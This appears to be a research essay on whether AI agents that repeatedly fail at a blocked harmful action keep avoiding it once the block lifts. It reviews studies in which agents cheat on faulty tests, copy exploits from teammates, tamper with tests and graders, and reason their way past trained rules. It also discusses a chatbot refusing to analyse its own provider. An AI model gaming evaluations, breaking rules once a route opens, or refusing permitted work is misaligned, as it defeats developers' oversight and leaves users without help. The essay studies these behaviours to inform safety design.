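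When the documentation left out the key detail, inexperienced agents succeeded 63 per cent of the time and agents with outdated experience only 23 per cent. With complete documentation, inexperienced agents almost always succeeded, while experienced agents still failed on most tasks. Experienced agents looked at the documentation before acting in at most 6 per cent of runs. Even when the tool's definition listed the new field, they succeeded only 49 per cent of the time. Their success rate fell with practice, from 46 per cent after one earlier task to 26 per cent after ten.

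This is the reverse of the locked door, because an action that used to work had stopped working. It is still relevant because an agent with a satisfactory routine may never read the notice that a better one is available. The wording and position of the notice matter too. When Xu and colleagues told the agents that the service had been updated and where to find details, success rose only from 46 to 50 per cent. An instruction to read the documentation raised it to 99 per cent when attached to the task itself, but lowered it to 29 per cent when placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A vague maintenance notice in the hallway might therefore have very little effect, while "the door is open" next to the agent's task would probably work.

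*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) also measured how often agents kept using outdated commands. After some commands stopped working, Qwen 3.6 27B made an average of 3.67 outdated calls per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. Adding a persistent memory reduced these figures to 2.05 and 0.44, so memory can help an agent give up an old belief as well as preserve it.

Knowledge from before the task can influence models in a similar way. *ICLWorld* (2026) includes a version of the tile game 2048 with unusual instructions. Models followed a rule far more often when it matched the game's familiar aims, such as a high score, than when it told them to keep the largest tile in a corner. This result shows a preference for familiar aims. It doesn't show that models fail to notice a change, because the rule differed between versions of the task but stayed the same during play.

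Bandit tasks show that some models would rarely retry a poor option. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that models settled too early on the option that had given the best rewards so far, and that some simply repeated the choice that appeared most often in their context. Models could also work out which option a good exploration rule would pick and then choose another. Reward training did not fix this in *When Greedy Wins* (2025), where trained models permanently abandoned the best option more often than the untrained model did. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), two options gave rewards equally often, but models almost always started with the same one, and early wins kept them choosing it.

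The rewards in these tasks never changed. Models can notice a change more quickly when every move reveals it. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) replaced an opponent's strategy halfway through a repeated game, and the models detected the switch within a few rounds. Every round showed the models how their opponent was playing, whereas an agent that has given up on a locked door no longer checks whether it is locked.

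### Watching other agents

Another agent's success can supply the missing evidence. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents whose weights were fixed. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions prohibited writing special code to pass a test and told the agent to report any task it could not complete. An agent was counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

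Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's previous program and labelled it accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns how to pass the test, that the method works and that the system seems to permit it. Vaid's variations partly separate these three things. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no label or author, the number that cheated rose only from 4 to 12 out of 60. In teams, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. Apparent permission therefore matters, but most agents still copied the cheat despite knowing about the penalty.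 They could also run the visible tests themselves and see that the cheat passed.

That result is evidence against the idea that agents can learn futility by watching others fail. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Seeing honest teammates fail increased cheating. When agents saw six honest but failing programs and no cheat, 14 per cent cheated, compared with none of those that started with an empty file.

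How long the effect lasts depends on what stays in the context. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. There, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A message from an honest agent could largely stop the spread if it arrived before the system had accepted the cheat. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

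Vaid's agents held back from cheating mainly because of a rule. They had not tried to cheat and failed, so the experiments show how fast information can end avoidance, but not how fast it ends learned futility. The same limit applies to *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, in which Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reward training to produce two models that exploited a flawed evaluator, then showed those models' programs to 14 other models.

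After seeing ten programs from the source that disguised its exploit as a test configuration file, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 85 per cent of its answers and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 per cent. But when one of GPT-5.5's answers failed and the evaluator returned the error message, the model then hacked about 25 per cent of the time. Someone who checked only first attempts would have concluded that GPT-5.5 had ignored the exploit.

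Hu and colleagues also worked out when an exploit that is still rare will spread. Suppose each agent sees *k* earlier programs that passed the evaluator, and a small fraction *x* of all such programs are hacks. An agent sees one hack with a probability of about *kx*. If it then copies the hack successfully with probability θ, and agents that see no hack pass honestly with probability *u*, hacks make up about *kxθ/u* of the next round's passing programs. The fraction therefore grows by a factor of

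R = k × θ / u

With five examples, a 10 per cent chance of copying and a 40 per cent chance of honest success, R is 1.25 and the exploit spreads. If honest success rises to 80 per cent, R falls to 0.63 and the exploit dies out. When honest work is hard, one agent that retries an abandoned action could therefore bring it back across a whole group, even if no other agent would retry it on its own.

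### Finding an exploit and keeping it

A single agent can carry a discovery from one task to the next in memory, much as a team can spread one through a shared file. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* had models play series of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with all earlier games in the series kept in context. The answer was in a hidden file that the models could find by searching the folders. Three models played 20 series each. They often needed several games to find the file, but once they had opened it, they almost always opened it again in later games. Two other models never opened it.

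Part of this pattern may reflect differences between runs, since a model that cheats once in a series was probably inclined to cheat in that series. The file was also readable from the start, so the models were discovering an opportunity rather than returning to one that had failed. An experimenter could adapt the design by locking the file for the first five games and then unlocking it without telling the models. If some models had tried to read the locked file and got an error, their behavior in the last five games would measure learned futility directly. Comparing runs with and without memory would show whether the recorded errors kept them from trying again.

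### Closing the route

Developers can also remove opportunities for exploits. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models long tasks that involved files and programs and allowed shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them instead of searching a large log. Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting access to files, protecting the scoring code, checking intermediate steps and varying their outputs. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs, while the success rate hardly changed, going from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent.

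This is good evidence for hardening, but it does not show what happens when the exploits become possible again. Thaman compared separate runs in two environments without retraining the models or carrying memory between runs, so no model had a chance to learn from the hardened version that exploits fail. If someone restored the original environment, the same models would start from the same weights and instructions, and the exploit rate should return to about 6.5 per cent. The hardening worked like an action mask or a lock, and what a model might learn from meeting such a lock many times remains untested.

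### Refusal and "learned incapacity"

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, applies the idea of learned helplessness to chatbots. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people prefer. In one 86-turn conversation, a model readily analysed other companies but repeatedly declined to analyse its own provider, giving reasons such as a lack of access to internal documents. Lee calls this selective withholding "learned incapacity" and suggests that training taught the model that attempts in certain areas go unrewarded.

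The evidence is far too thin to establish that. It comes from a single conversation with a single model, and Lee makes no causal claim. The paper does offer a formula for the tendency to refuse,

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(A − C)))

where A is the pressure to comply with policy, C is the model's competence at the task and β sets how sharply refusal responds to the difference. But Lee infers A and C from the conversation itself. A refusal can always be put down to high pressure, so the formula describes the pattern without testing an explanation of it.

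Even if the account were right, this would mostly not be learned futility, because a model that gets a low reward when evaluators dislike its answer has been punished or judged wrong. Someone would have to change the provider's rules, rather than remove an obstacle, before such an answer could be rewarded.

An experimenter could test the model's explanation in Lee's example by giving it the internal documents it says it lacks. If it still declined to answer, missing access could not be the whole reason. If it answered, it might have declined earlier because it had learned that such requests were futile, or just because it was right that it lacked the information. To tell these apart, the experimenter would need to know whether the model had tried to get the documents during training.

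Vaid's results complicate any test that only tells agents an action now works. Agents under an explicit rule against cheating mostly complied until they saw a cheat accepted, so one line of text can end a refusal as well as learned futility. A better experiment would tell some agents that an action now works but is still prohibited, and others that it is now allowed but still fails. Agents that had avoided the action because it was futile should become more willing to try it only if told that it works, and those that had refused on principle only if told that it is allowed.

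## The safety argument and its premises

In the case for relying on learned futility, a developer makes a harmful action, such as reading the payroll files, fail every time the agent tries it in training. Other actions earn reward, so the agent shifts to them and eventually stops trying the harmful one. Later the block stops working, perhaps because an administrator changes a permission. The agent could now do harm, but it doesn't discover this because it would have to try the action again to find out.

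Learned futility is attractive as a safety mechanism because the developer doesn't have to explain to the agent what counts as harm or give it good aims. The agent's learned avoidance also provides a second layer of protection if the block fails. It requires little extra work, since developers block harmful actions anyway.

The best evidence that an agent can miss such a change comes from a card game. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, used PPO to train an agent to play *Slay the Spire 2*, in which a player builds a deck of cards over a series of fights. One card, Forgotten Ritual, used to give energy, which a player needs to play other cards, and the agent took it three of every four times it could. Then the game's makers changed the card to give energy only if another card had left the fight in the same turn. The agent rarely met this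 condition. The rate at which it took the card halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero.

Wang and colleagues then restored the old rule. The adapted agent had 156 chances to take the card and never did. When training continued, it still didn't take the card for roughly 200 million decisions, even though the training included an entropy bonus. The agent needed 400 to 500 million decisions to regain about half its former preference for the card, more than ten times as long as it had taken to give the card up. Plasticity loss probably doesn't explain the delay, because a network that had already trained on 3.5 billion decisions adapted to the rule change as fast as a fresh copy.

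This is the closest anyone has come to blocking an action, training the agent, and then unblocking the action. But the card had once worked, and the rule change made it conditional instead of useless. The delay was also short in real time, since 200 million decisions take between 7 and 19 hours of training at the speeds the paper reports.

To protect anyone for longer than that, the argument needs five premises:

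- The agent really tried the action and failed.
- It learned that the action is useless, not that it is useless while blocked.
- It will neither explore nor train further.
- Nothing else will tell it that the action now works.
- The chance of an attempt stays negligible however often the agent acts.

### Rewards an agent never obtained

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) makes a related argument that agents do not come to seek rewards they never obtained. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led it to put the trash away. The robot may work out that the button has this effect, but no plan to press the button has ever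 been strengthened, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize it.

Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in the real world. If they did, a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world would raise the value of every step toward it, until the learner set off to get it. Real learners don't try everything, so they never discover most rewards. An agent might still press the button by accident early in training, so Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can predict what pressing it would do.

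This view differs from learned futility because the robot has never tried the button and so has no failures to learn from. Once it understands the button, Turner expects it to leave the button alone, because pressing it would change what the robot cares about and less trash would get put away. Such an agent can know that the action works and still decline, which nobody can expect from an agent that has only learned futility.

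Turner limits the argument to policy gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world, and one objection is that this covers too few algorithms. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern answered that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For instance, a planner with an accurate map can find a route to a reward it has never collected.

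Language models raise another difficulty, because they have read about rewards and graders before they receive their first reward. Turner notes that starting from such a model changes the picture in ways the essay doesn't analyse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested models of this kind. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, an automatic grader rewards a coding style f while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite style. In the other set, the two preferences are swapped. The measure is

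grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f) − (rate of f when the grader wants the opposite)

The gap grew during a reward-training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. It was also much larger in a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward hack, at 86 percentage points on one coding style compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This result weakens the case for learned futility, because these models changed their behaviour to suit a reward they had only read about. It doesn't refute Turner's narrower claim, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, whatever the reason.

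Ordinary reward hacking is weaker evidence against Turner. Most of it is what Anthropic's *Reward tampering* calls specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of a task but not its intent. The models that Wu and Tang trained started rewriting their own tests at the first step, before doing so had earned them any reward. But these early rewrites contained ordinary checks, so they may have come from a habit of writing tests rather than from an effort to get reward.

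### The agent really tried and failed

This premise is the easiest of the five to check, because the developer can count failed attempts in the training logs. Developers already take steps to make such attempts fail. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a coding model's developers graded each submission in a separate environment, so that the model could not carry changes from its own environment into the program that checked its work. They removed the later project history, which could have revealed the answer. Another model examined the submissions that passed, and any it classified as a successful hack earned zero reward.

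But a log with few attempts doesn't establish the premise. The agent may never have explored the action, or a mask may have removed it. A model trained with GRPO may have learned nothing even from many failures if no attempt in the same groups succeeded.

If an overseer blocks the agent by replacing its actions, Q-learning ignores the interventions, and Langlois and Everitt proved that it ends up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. Other learners respond to the overseer, but they may do so by moving to situations where the overseer intervenes less, or by adjusting the policy so that the overseer approves it. Blocked attempts would become less frequent in those cases too, even though the agent had not given up on anything.

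### It learned "useless", not "useless while blocked"

If the block is always there and nothing marks its presence, training can't teach the agent that the action would work without it. Agents also tend to draw broader lessons than their failures support. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes a game in which an agent based on Opus 5 tried to fuse two gems, jade and opal, and got worthless slag. It had tried no other fusion, but its instructions for a later round, which the system revised from experience, told it never to attempt any second- or third-tier fusion. A rule that broad would keep the agent from trying an action even after the obstacle was gone.

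The agent in the card game learned something narrower. When Wang and colleagues made the enabling play for it, it often then played Forgotten Ritual, the card it no longer chose for its deck. AlphaDefect, another team's agent for the same game, did the same. The experimenters altered its inputs and showed that its choice depended on the on-screen signal that the card's condition was met. Both agents could tell when the card would work, but they rarely took the earlier step that would make it work. An agent like this might act at once if a block fails in a visible way, such as a door standing ajar.

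An agent's behaviour during training can't show which lesson it has learned. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of every level. It had learned to run to the right, which looked the same as seeking the coin as long as the coin stayed there. Similarly, an agent that has learned that an action is useless behaves the same as one that has learned it is useless while blocked, until someone lifts the block. A language model's training text also favours the narrower lesson, because it includes many examples of permissions that someone later granted.

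### It will neither explore nor train further

A developer can give the agent what *Two notions of a goal* calls a training cut-off and make it always take its most probable action. In a small agent without memory, this makes the avoidance permanent as long as the inputs look the same.

But developers have the strongest reason to resume training just after the environment has changed, which is also when the frozen avoidance matters. A later update to the card game cut one trained agent's win rate from 55 to 21 per cent, a drop that few companies would leave uncorrected. Once training resumes, switching off exploration may not be enough to preserve the avoidance. The agent began to return to Forgotten Ritual when the game itself occasionally placed a copy in its hand.

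Other routine work on a model can end the avoidance. A reset may erase it, and when Beigi and colleagues restored a flawed evaluator, hacking returned within 22 steps. Companies also replace their language models often, and the new model may have been trained without the block, in which case it has not learned that the blocked behavior is futile.

### Nothing else will tell it

This premise is safe for a game-playing agent that receives only the state of the board. It is partly defensible for language-model agents, which often fail to look for information that would correct an old belief. But many of them act on that information once they receive it, and one accepted cheat by a teammate can start others cheating.

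A model can also learn such news through training. Højmark and colleagues placed models in a situation where they had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish the task without it. The researchers had first used invented documents to teach one copy that the grader rewarded honesty and another that it rewarded finishing the task by any means. This made little difference to how honestly the model behaved at a checkpoint from early in reward training, but a large difference at a late one. No copy had to discover by trial and error what the grader rewarded. If a developer trained a model on text that included a report of a broken lock, the model might likewise start using the door without first opening it by chance.

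### The chance of an attempt stays negligible at scale

If an agent tries an action with probability p at each of N opportunities, the expected number of attempts is p × N. Even a retry rate of one in a million gives an expected 1,000 attempts over a billion decisions. The six small agents of Wang and colleagues made more than 29 billion decisions in training.

If the agent attempts the action with probability p at each of N opportunities, the chance that it never does so is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). For that chance to reach 95 per cent over a billion opportunities, p must be below about 1 in 20 billion. To demonstrate such a rate with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would have to watch the agent pass up the action about 58 billion times in a row, which is 58 times the number of opportunities in the deployment. The policy gradient learner in the hallway, whose retry rate falls as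 about 10/t, would need about 200 billion visits to reach that rate.

These figures assume that the agent has stopped learning. If the hallway learner started with a one-in-a-million chance of taking the door and kept learning, it would be as likely to take the door as the detour after about 10 million visits, within the first 1% of the deployment.

The best defence of the safety argument is that most decisions give the agent no opportunity to cause harm. Suppose the agent meets the unlocked payroll folder in only one decision in a million, and makes an attempt at one in a million of those opportunities. A billion decisions would then produce 1,000 opportunities and an average of 0.001 attempts. Serious harm may also take several unlikely steps. If it took three, each with an independent chance of one in a million, they would almost certainly not all occur together, even in a billion opportunities.

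The steps are unlikely to be independent, though, because an agent that has opened the folder is in a new situation, where it may be quite likely to read the next file. Retry rates also vary between situations. An average of one in a million could mean one in a thousand in a rare kind of situation and almost zero elsewhere. Ordinary use would seldom produce that situation, but a user who discovered it could recreate it at will.

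### What the developer pays

The agent must attempt the harmful action in training, and the block must stop it every time. One success can encourage the action more than many failures discourage it. With GRPO, a single success in a group of eight attempts has about seven times the weight of each failure. Failed attempts can also precede better ones, as when Wu and Tang's models later found an exploit that worked. For actions that are dangerous even to attempt, the developer would have to use a simulation, and a capable agent might learn that the action fails only there.

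Avoidance can also spread to legitimate uses of the same action, as Zabounidis and colleagues showed for ladders and doors. The Beam developers' removal of project history might carry this risk. A coding model that searches the history in training and finds nothing useful may stop looking there, even though ordinary projects include it and programmers have good reasons to consult it. Agents that give up easily also miss improvements. The update that hurt one of the card-game agents also strengthened 12 of its cards, but after 300 million more decisions the agent still almost never took eight of them.

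Developers may also mistake an absence of attempts for good values. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that several different motivations can produce behaviour that training rewards. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that similar behaviour in training can therefore lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. An agent that had merely given up on the payroll files would pass an audit of its respect for privacy. Its developers might then give it wider permissions, which would let its next attempt succeed.

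### Three alternatives when the block fails

A developer could instead add a second, independent barrier, remove the agent's ability to do harm, or train it to refuse. The table compares what happens when the original block fails.

| Protection | When the original block fails | What would end the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Learned futility | The agent passes the action by until it retries or hears the news. | A lucky attempt, information or further training |
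| A barrier that stays in place | Attempts still fail. | A change that removes this barrier too |
| Removal of the capability | The agent may try, but lacks the knowledge or skill. | Relearning, outside help or someone restoring the capability |
| Trained values | The agent may know that the action works and still decline. | Training that rewards the action, or reasoning that the rule doesn't apply |

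The additional barrier is the only one of these safeguards that doesn't depend on anything inside the agent, so it stays in place when the agent is retrained or replaced with a new model. But one change can remove both barriers, for example if the same administrator account controls them.

Removing a capability works best when the harm requires rare knowledge. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method from July 2026 that confines knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses to particular modules of a language model, which developers can switch on or off. With a module off, the model should lack that knowledge no matter how often it tries to use it. The method would do little to keep an agent out of the payroll folder, since opening a file takes no special knowledge and an agent that couldn't open files would be useless for office work.

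Trained values are the only option that could still restrain the agent after it learns that the action works. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested how well trained values persist when later training rewards violating them. They taught OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b a constitution of five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They used invented documents, example answers and rewards from a judge that checked answers against the constitution. They then rewarded the opposite behaviour in two separate experiments.

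In one experiment, models earned reward for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b went from answering 8 per cent of such requests harmfully to 82 per cent in 60 training steps. The models with character training had reached 60 per cent by then, and were about level with the original after 120 steps. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts held them to 65 per cent. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the models with character training reasoned that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did so in only 34 per cent.

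The other experiment rewarded hacking in coding tasks. The original model's hack rate on one set of impossible programming problems rose from 3 to 38 per cent, and the models with character training learned to hack too. Mixing in questions about the constitution, at about a quarter of each training step, made no difference. But on simpler written tasks unlike the training environments, the models with character training still hacked about half as often as the original.

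Khursheed and colleagues tested one small model, and every coding environment in the hacking experiment was hackable, which is harsher than most real training. On one of the two coding tests, character training had not reduced hacking even before the opposing rewards began, so that part of the result may reflect values that never carried over to coding. The experiment is also weaker evidence for preferring learned futility to values than it appears, because rewarding the avoided action ends learned futility, which would therefore be expected to fail the same test. The experiment didn't test a frozen model that finds a previously blocked action available and gets no reward for taking it.

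### A test that a developer could run

The basic experiment is to block an action, train the agent, unblock the action without notice and see what happens. The action should be a harmless stand-in, such as opening a folder of dummy payroll files. Four groups of agents would separate the main explanations:

| Group | During training | At the change |
|---|---|---|
| Always failed | Every attempt fails. | The action starts to work. |
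| Never tried | A mask removes the action. | The mask comes off and the action works. |
| Once succeeded | The action works at first, then fails until attempts are as rare as in the first group. | The action works again. |
| Still blocked | Every attempt fails. | Nothing changes. |

The experimenters would freeze one copy of each agent to measure its retry rate and let another keep learning to measure its recovery time. The frozen copies should choose actions the way they would in deployment. Wang and colleagues usually have their agents take the most probable action during testing, which can make a retry rate of several per cent look like zero. Even if the agents sampled their actions, 156 refusals in a row would be consistent with a retry rate of up to 1.9 per cent. Where an action is a single choice, the experimenters can read its probability directly from the model, as Sanchez-Corcuera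 and colleagues did, instead of waiting for the agent to take it.

For the copies that keep learning, the experimenters should report the two parts of recovery time separately. They should also force further copies to make some attempts at the action, and give other copies a one-line notice that it now works. Each group needs many training runs, because a single run could easily mislead if outcomes are as all-or-nothing as in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzles.

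If agents that once succeeded resume the action faster than agents that always failed, and both groups start from the same rate of attempts, then patching an exploit that an agent has already used protects less than blocking it from the start. Agents that never tried the action will probably attempt it much more often than either group once the mask is removed, and the difference would measure how much avoidance the failures had produced. If attempts also rise in the group that is still blocked, the avoidance is fading without any change in the environment.

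*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, says that reports on reward hacking should give the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole closes. A report on learned futility would also need to give the rate of exploitation after the loophole reopens and the number of opportunities used to measure it. A developer could then multiply that rate by the number of opportunities expected in deployment to estimate how many exploits would occur.
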